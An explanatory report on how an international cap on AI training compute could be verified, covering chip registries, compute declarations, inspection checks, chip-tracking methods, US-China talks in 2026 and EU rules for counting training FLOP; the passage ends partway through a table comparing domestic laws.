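# Using AI compute and training records to verify an international agreement, and what those records reveal

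## What an agreement would limit and which records would show compliance

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could cap the computing power that a country or company uses to build an AI model, and require the parties to keep records proving that they stayed under the cap. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might check compliance with one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American policy research organization RAND, divides verification into parts.

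The records would contain more information than an inspector needs to check compliance. An inspector who uses chip counts and hours of use to check whether a party exceeded a compute cap would also learn roughly how large the party's model is and how quickly the party is advancing.

### Chips, training and computing power

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these weights by repeatedly comparing the program's predictions with a large amount of text or other data and adjusting the weights slightly each time. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both training and inference use AI chips, which do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. According to Baker and colleagues, leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands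 of these chips by early 2025.

The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. Data-center operators more naturally count in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilization, the share of that speed that a job turns into useful model operations. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a training run achieves 40 percent utilization. One chip-hour then yields 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days supply 21.6 million chip-hours, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

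An agreement would set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule might ban larger training runs or set requirements for them. Published proposals differ on both the threshold and the rule.

Governments worry about what a model can do, but an agreement might limit compute instead, partly for practical reasons. Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors can account for AI computing less intrusively than for electricity, which has countless other uses, or for data and algorithms, which take up almost no physical space. Chips are also easier to track because they come from a narrow supply chain. Compute is also linked to capability, since developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more of it.

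Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a pre-training run (the long first phase, in which a model learns from bulk data) is only "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training or inference as well. Algorithms keep improving, so a given ability takes fewer FLOP each year. Baker and colleagues infer from this, and from the growing supply of faster chips, that no fixed limit can hold back a capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while other people prepare defenses. They also concede that a dangerous model could do harm without running at large scale.

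Scher and Thiergart write that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous AI development according to whether an international body had approved a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They use a compute threshold instead because they find that approach hard to discuss while the understanding of AI safety is so underdeveloped.

### Who reports, who checks, and what they exchange

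The declaring party, which technical papers call the "prover", is the state or company that reports its chips and how it used them. The verifier checks the reports. It could be an international body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is for nuclear material, or the other state, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's arsenals. Punishing violators is a separate job. The IAEA mostly refers apparent violations to states, chiefly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. An agreement can treat a party's refusal to cooperate as a violation or as a sign of one.

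Four kinds of record would carry most of the evidence:

- A chip registry lists AI chips by serial number, with the owner and location of each. From it a verifier learns how much computing power a party holds, and so how large a training run the party could attempt.
- A compute declaration states how much training compute went into a particular model, ideally with the chips, hours and utilization behind the total. The verifier compares the total with the threshold.
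- A data-center log records which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. It allows compute accounting, which means checking that the declared jobs add up to all the computing the facility did.
- A training transcript documents a single training run through the order of its data, its settings, its code and the intermediate weights saved along the way. A verifier who reruns a stretch of the transcript and arrives at matching weights has good evidence that the run happened as declared.

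Parties would mind showing some of these records much more than others. Baker and colleagues regard facts about who owns which chips as less sensitive, and point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were. Facts about how a party used its chips are more sensitive, because a full declaration of use would include the model's weights and the training code, which are the most valuable things an AI company has. They therefore want parties to submit such material through technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests on files without reading them.

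### Four checks

Baker and colleagues started from a framework the IAEA uses and reduced the verifier's work to four checks. The table shows the kind of cheating each check guards against and the most directly relevant records.

| Check | What the verifier confirms | Violation it guards against | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared uses are accurate | A false account of a training run | Training transcript, compute declaration |
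| 1B | Declared uses have the required properties | An honest account of a run that breaks a rule, filed in the hope that nobody notices | Compute declaration and, under some rules, the model itself |
| 2A | Declared clusters have no undeclared uses | A secret training run in a known data center | Data-center log |
| 2B | No undeclared clusters exist | A hidden data center, or chips scattered over many sites | Chip registry |

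A cluster here means a set of chips under one party's control, even if the chips are in different places. If all four statements are true, the party cannot have broken the rules by using AI chips on a large scale. "Large scale" means roughly thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The framework does not cover smaller activity, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computers.

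Suppose the agreement sets a cap of 10^25 FLOP per model, and an owner has the 10,000 chips from the earlier calculation. For a 90-day period, the owner declares one training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which took about 5.6 million chip-hours, and reports that the other 16 million chip-hours went to inference. For check 1A, the verifier reruns samples of the training run to see whether it produced the declared model with the declared amount of computing. For check 1B, the verifier then compares that amount with the cap, and the run passes because it is under the cap.

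Check 2A is harder. Sixteen million chip-hours of training would be about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the cap, so the verifier needs evidence that the chips spent those hours on inference. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The margin in this example is small, because another 1.4 million chip-hours of training on the declared model would put it over the limit. For check 2B, the verifier looks for a second stock of chips elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, since many small sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might be networked to train one model.

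In practice no check yields certainty, and a verifier might settle for, say, 90 percent confidence. A party that intends to cheat will try to evade the check least likely to catch it, so the whole arrangement is about as reliable as its weakest check. Small violations spread over several checks can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for example by setting the threshold within each check at half the overall threshold.

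Much of the technology is unfinished. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research before they can be used, although inspectors with physical access to data centers could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more work is done. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start sooner, but their results would be less certain.

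Nobody in the example had to judge the model itself. Checks 1A, 2A and 2B concern what computers did and where they are, so they may demand great technical skill but don't require deciding whether a model is dangerous. Only check 1B can require a judgment about the model, depending on the rule. Checking a cap on FLOP takes only arithmetic. But Baker and colleagues also list hypothetical rules that would require developers to test advanced models for risks to international security, or to stop work on a model while it posed "unmanageable" risks. Under the second of these rules, someone would have to decide which risks are unmanageable.

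They add that the infrastructure for running tests need not depend on the rule being checked. Equipment that can confirm which model a party trained, and then run an agreed program on it, could measure the model's knowledge of biological weapons about as readily as it could total the FLOP used in training. A verifier authorized only to count FLOP might therefore be able to do much more, limited by the terms of the agreement and any restrictions the parties had built into the equipment.

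### Compliance findings and safety assessments

A compliance finding is the verifier's conclusion about whether a party kept to an agreed limit, while a safety assessment is a judgment of how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards suffice. A model trained well below the cap might still have learned something hazardous from a small, specialized dataset. A party that trains a model above the cap has broken the agreement even if the model is harmless. Baker and colleagues make the same point about rules in general, noting that even if a verifier establishes beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of FLOP to train, a separate analysis is needed to determine whether that number addresses the concern behind the rule. Nuclear law similarly distinguishes safeguards, which guard against the diversion of material to weapons, from safety, which guards against accidents.

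The claim that treaty compliance can be "separated" from safety assessment can mean two things, which are easily confused. One is that the verifier can reach its finding on compliance without judging whether any model is safe. The other is that the verifier can do its work without passing on information that would let a government, a rival company or the public judge a model's safety for themselves.

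Limiting what a verifier judges does not limit what it discloses, so negotiators would need to settle the two separately. A verifier that only enforces a cap on FLOP does not judge safety, but if it publishes each party's chip counts and training totals, outsiders can estimate how capable the models are and who is ahead. An agreement could instead require a test for dangerous abilities, which the verifier runs inside a trusted cluster, a small isolated set of computers that both sides accept as secure. If the cluster outputs only "pass" or "fail", the verifier judges safety, at least by the agreed test, but outsiders learn almost nothing beyond the verdict.

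### Where the diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but so far have not publicly discussed caps. Chinese officials announced in May 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two sides had held a first round by late September, even while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

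China and the United States put the arrangement in writing during Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

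Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish basic guardrails. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work.

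None of these accounts reports an agreed limit on training compute. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026), published before the Shenzhen meeting, reported that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments are therefore closer to discussing how to assess safety than to counting each other's chips.

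Chips are the most contentious subject between the United States and China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials kept export controls out of the September talks on the incident channel. The United States also tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Export controls could help or hinder a future agreement. Scher and Thiergart think they make verification easier because they concentrate chips in fewer countries. But a government under such controls has a reason not to tell the other side how many chips it has managed to acquire. Baker and colleagues see a possible trade: if inspectors could confirm how a buyer uses its chips, the United States might be able to relax blanket bans and still keep the chips out of military projects.

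## How a chip registry counts chips and traces their owners

To rule out a secret cluster, a verifier has to know how many AI chips exist and who has them. No international registry holds that information yet, but factory records, shipping papers and US export filings contain parts of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a US registry kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an international agreement would need to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and find every existing chip and bring it under the same monitoring.

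### One chip from factory to scrap

Most of the world's AI computing power comes from chips designed by the American company Nvidia and manufactured by the Taiwanese company TSMC. TSMC would make the first registry entry for these chips, stating how many processors it had produced and for which designer. Inspectors at the factory could compare that number with the silicon used and the processors rejected in testing. US rules already require certain chip factories to send BIS a similar report each quarter, identifying some of the designers they work for.

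The next step is packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data quickly. The packaging company would report how many finished chips it shipped, and inspectors could check that number against the memory makers' deliveries. If each chip takes eight stacks and the memory makers delivered 800,000, the packager should be able to account for about 100,000 chips, including rejects. Each finished chip has a serial number, and advanced AI chips also contain a unique cryptographic key, a secret number built into the hardware that can be used to verify the chip's identity electronically.

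The seller would add an entry to the registry for each sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors and then many scattered small resellers. Exports from the United States already come with a license or an exemption, an invoice, a purchase order and a statement of the buyer's intended use. The exporter files the shipment's details with the US government in advance, the carrier issues a waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse logs the arrival. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips at random and following each through the whole chain of documents. They rate this check's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents and companies can hide their owners.

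When chips are installed, the data center's owner would record each one's building and rack in the registry. Inspectors would take the registry's list for a building, count the chips there, and check the serial numbers of a random sample against the list. BIS would struggle to supply that list today because its license and export records show how many chips an exporter has sent to a customer over the years, not how many should now be in a given building.

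Serial numbers are also only labels, which can be tampered with. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the indictment alleges that the scheme included staging fake equipment for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the machines work and to check for tampered labels. Switching on a chip and using its built-in key to confirm its identity is a stronger but slower test.

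Chips are easiest to lose track of when they are resold. Nvidia and the server builders aren't liable under US law for what a reseller does later unless they know that it intends to divert the chips, although they must ask questions if there are warning signs. US export law does apply to foreign resellers, but tracing a chip through a foreign company's books may be impractical without help from that company's government. A registry could require both the buyer and the seller to report each transfer, so that a report from only one of them would prompt an inquiry. Koopmanschap and Barten's version goes further by presuming that any transfer out of the monitored system is forbidden.

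The last entry records the chip's destruction. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would scrap roughly 450 a year, and one who reported 5,000 failures would need to explain them. But one center's failure rate is only a rough guide to another's, and an owner could report working chips as broken. A verifier would therefore do better to ask for the failed chips, match their serial numbers and watch someone destroy them.

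### Why new chips are easier to count than old ones

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging, with no rival of comparable scale or yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could therefore watch nearly all new supply. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today and probably for some years. A much lower compute cap would make it worthwhile to hide smaller factories that make cruder chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be defeated by hidden data centers before hidden factories.

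Their analysis leaves out how the United States and China would check each other. China's Huawei makes its own Ascend AI chips, so a registry that covered only Nvidia's suppliers would miss some of China's chips. China would have to admit inspectors to Huawei's suppliers, and the United States and its partners would have to accept inspection of their own suppliers.

Chips already sold are much harder to count, because they passed through many hands before a registry existed. In principle, the search for them has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. If every later chip goes straight from the factory into the registry, none will be added to hidden stocks. But the task grows with each year of delay. The research group Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

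### How many existing chips have known owners

In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Of these, 15.7 million, or 78 percent, had been traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Only about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total, had a known address in a catalogued facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

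All these figures come from Epoch AI and are less certain than they appear. The 20.2 million total is probably in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed, rather than physical chips. *AI Chip Owners*, the Epoch AI database behind the total, measures capacity in this unit and counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3. The size of the total also fits the unit, since The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch's January 2026 figure in H100-equivalents. A registry would therefore contain fewer than 20.2 million serial numbers, and would have to record each chip's model so that a verifier could convert the count into computing power.

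Epoch AI estimates who owns chips by dividing chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and spending figures, according to its *Methodology*. Nvidia has said, for example, that about half its data-center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. This method shows roughly how many chips Microsoft owns, but it can't identify the owner of a particular chip. Epoch's sales figures also include chips that haven't been installed yet, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers.

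Epoch has since estimated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This concentration helps a verifier, since registering five cooperative owners would cover most of the world's capacity. Epoch has not published a newer world total to replace the 20.2 million, but the total must now be well above that, given how quickly sales have grown.

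Smuggled chips are a known source of error in the ownership figures. Epoch leaves them out of its estimate for China, so it must be counting them under other owners, probably in the "other" category. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is more than 45 times the size of a 10,000-chip cluster, which could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days. The true number is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, of which there are more than ten. The total would be twice the known amount if those schemes make up half of all smuggling, and ten times if they make up a tenth.

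### Finding chips that nobody declared

Registries and inspections can only confirm what someone has declared. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA once concentrated on inspecting declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons program in the 1980s. For chips, the main independent check is to look for the buildings that house them.

Satellites find data centers largely by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this reliable above roughly 10 megawatts (MW), the power drawn by about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their evidence is thin. It rests on one classifier, which found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. The signs fade quickly as facilities shrink, while the number of places to search rises:

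| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible outside | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the equipment fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

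These odds apply when nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government conceals one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

Whether this matters depends on the cap. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. At the speed and utilization used in the earlier example, about 320 chips could reach that limit in 90 days, and a satellite would be very unlikely to detect them. Reaching a cap of 10^27 FLOP in the same period would take about 320,000 chips, which would be very hard to conceal. An agreement with a low cap would therefore depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory, backed by whistleblowers and intelligence work.

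### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Inspectors can't visit every chip often, so researchers have looked for ways to check locations remotely. In the leading method, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip answers using its built-in key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away (200,000 × 0.002 ÷ 2). Replies to several servers narrow the area further. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the method as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

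Developers have already built a rudimentary version of this location check for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But a chip can respond to the servers only once it is installed and connected, so the method would not detect chips diverted during shipping or storage. An adversary might also manipulate the timing or compromise the servers. Placing more servers near likely diversion routes and registering each chip to a specific site would make evasion harder.

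The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the alternatives in an October 2026 report. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that the team judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks passed. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, delay checks always detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. But Feldgoise said delay checks have serious limitations and inspections remain useful for following up. He expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

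CSET rejects one method as insufficiently secure, but Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high. A regulator would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might send a substitute. They disagree with CSET partly because they think a check is worth having if it makes cheating more expensive, even if a determined cheat could beat it. An arms-control verifier checking a government would have reason to prefer CSET's stricter standard.

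These studies were written for export control, where the aim is usually to find out whether a chip has entered a forbidden country. Under an agreement between the United States and China, both countries would lawfully hold chips, and the verifier would need to know whether a chip was in its declared building. A check accurate to 200 kilometers can't distinguish a declared data center from a secret one in the next city. The verifier would need a trusted server in or beside each declared site, which requires the host government's consent.

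### Registry-like duties in US law

US export law already makes some companies keep parts of a registry. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips must maintain inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. General export record-keeping rules don't require such logs, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding that requirement.

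A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 adds reporting requirements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the US government sees a risk of diversion. Shipments to qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

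The same rule covers data centers anywhere that rent out computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (an official measure of chip speed), which is about 760 H100s. The license requirement can also apply when the use changes after export, so a data center's owner has to keep track of its customers as well as its chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns or controls them. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

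The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which it could satisfy with delay checks or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, which might give owners time to prepare.

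The Chip Security Act was not law as of early December 2026. In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, had called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supported a slate of bills restricting sales of advanced chips to China. It is unclear from the item whether the Chip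 Security Act is among them.

### What ownership can and cannot prove

An owner's chip count can sometimes be enough to show that they have stayed under a cap on training compute. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and an owner has 300 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Running at peak speed for a year, the chips could perform at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations. If the owner isn't renting or borrowing other chips, an inspector can conclude that the owner hasn't trained a model above the cap within the year, without seeing what the chips are doing.

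A registry shows only that the large owners, who hold most of the world's chips, could violate the agreement. It doesn't identify who would be training the model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* treats use as a separate question from ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so a registry would list most of the chips they use under Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Google's own chips serve its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch can't tell which of these uses is largest.

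A chip's location reveals little about who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The registry entry would be the same in both cases.

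## How training compute is calculated and declared

An agreement that caps training compute would need a compute declaration for each large model, as well as a chip registry. The developer has to calculate the figure because AI chips don't yet have a trustworthy meter. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they exist for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

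### Two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to work out a total. The hardware method puts the earlier conversion from chip-hours into a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second and U is the utilization. If a developer runs 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 45 percent utilization, the total is 10^4 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.45, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

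The architecture method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly weights. D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Training a model with 540 billion parameters on 10.8 trillion tokens takes 6 × 5.4 × 10^11 × 1.08 × 10^13 operations, again about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

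The 6 in the formula comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It leaves out the arithmetic for relating each token to the others in the input, which the Commission treats as negligible for large models.

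Utilization is the weak point of the hardware method, as one of the Commission's examples shows. A model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilization and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the architecture formula to give the same total, the model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest dataset in the Commission's other examples. Probably either the true utilization was much lower or the chips spent much of their time on other work.

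The architecture method avoids this problem, but it requires the developer to count parameters and tokens, and many companies keep those numbers secret. A verifier who received the inputs to both formulas could check one result against the other. In the 3.5 × 10^25 example, the two results agree if utilization is 45 percent, which is plausible. If the developer had declared only 5,000 chips, utilization would have to be 90 percent, and the verifier would have good reason to suspect that the developer had used other chips too.

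### Which operations count

Both formulas fit the main training run best, but developers also do a lot of other computing. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. Several of these choices about what to count can change the total substantially.

One question is how to count reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as math problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, about 2 operations per parameter per token, so counting 6 for every token would overstate the total. Chips also tend to reach lower utilization while a model is generating text. If the developer in the example adds 60 days of reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 chips at 15 percent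 utilization, that adds about 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Applying the main run's 45 percent utilization to those 60 days would instead add 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to the declaration.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. The Commission wants developers to count the compute used to generate it, including for samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A developer could therefore apparently lower its declared total by publishing the data it generated.

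The largest omission may be distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent". The compute used to train the parent doesn't count toward the student's total. A student with 54 billion parameters might train on 10.8 trillion tokens, including a trillion written privately by the 540-billion-parameter model from the example. Training the student would take 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the private text about 1.1 × 10^24, so the declared total would be 4.6 × 10^24. Yet the student may have gained much of its ability from the parent, whose training took 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ansari lists distillation among the ways a developer might get around a compute threshold.

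Developers also abandon runs that go badly. The Commission lets them exclude compute that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research. A developer who abandons a large run after 18 days and restarts from scratch could therefore exclude about 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the new run starts from the old run's weights, the earlier compute counts. A treaty verifier would want a record of the abandoned run in either case, because its chip-hours would still appear in the data center's logs.

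Many models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should be the number of active parameters. A model with 540 billion parameters that uses 54 billion at a time needs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10.8 trillion tokens. A developer who counted all 540 billion parameters would overstate the compute tenfold.

Low-precision arithmetic can also cause errors. Chips can work faster when they represent each number with fewer bits, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles from 16 bits to 8. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a run in 8-bit arithmetic has the same total as a run in 16-bit arithmetic but may finish in half the time. In the hardware formula, the developer has to use the peak speed for the precision of the run. A developer who entered the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run, but measured utilization against the 8-bit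 speed, would report about half the true total. An agreement could instead weight each operation by its number of bits, as US export rules do when they rate chips, but then the declared totals wouldn't be comparable with those under EU law.

Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips do 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The Commission excludes the repeated work, as does utilization when it is defined by useful model operations. A meter on the chip would count this work, so in the example it would show the chips running at 60 percent of their peak speed rather than 45 percent, and a total one-third higher than the declared one.

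### How honest totals can differ

These choices can lead two honest developers to report very different totals for identical work. Suppose each completes the 90-day main run, repeating the forward pass to save memory, and then the 60 days of reinforcement learning. Each has also abandoned one 18-day run. Finally, each has used an older model of the same size to generate 9.6 trillion tokens of private synthetic data and kept a tenth of them. Generating the full set took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

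| What the developer counts | Declared total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The main run only | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| The main run and reinforcement learning | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Those two stages and all the synthetic data, as the EU guidelines require | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| Everything the chips did, including the abandoned run and the repeated calculations | 7.2 × 10^25 |

Under a cap of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer would comply using either of the first two counts but violate the cap using either of the others. An agreement would therefore have to define which compute counts toward the cap in as much detail as it defines the cap itself.

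The EU guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers count all the compute that contributed to its capabilities. For other general-purpose models, they count only the compute that directly changed the parameters.

Measurement error also makes declared figures vary. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If the true total is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could acceptably report anything from about 2.7 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25. The Commission still wants the figure to two significant digits, which is more precision than a 30 percent margin can support.

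The margin exists partly because developers must make some estimates before training ends. A treaty could allow a wide margin for the advance estimate and require a more exact figure afterwards. The treaty would still have to specify whether a party complies when its estimate is just under the cap but the margin of error extends above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

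### What existing laws require

Domestic laws already use compute thresholds, mostly to decide which developers have safety duties. None of the laws below caps training compute.

| Law | Threshold | Who receives the compute figure | Is the figure public? | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | No, but the Commission must publish a list of the models | None required with the notice; separate duties to assess and reduce risks |
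| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Nobody | No duty to publish it | Public report at release; large developers add summaries of risk assessments |
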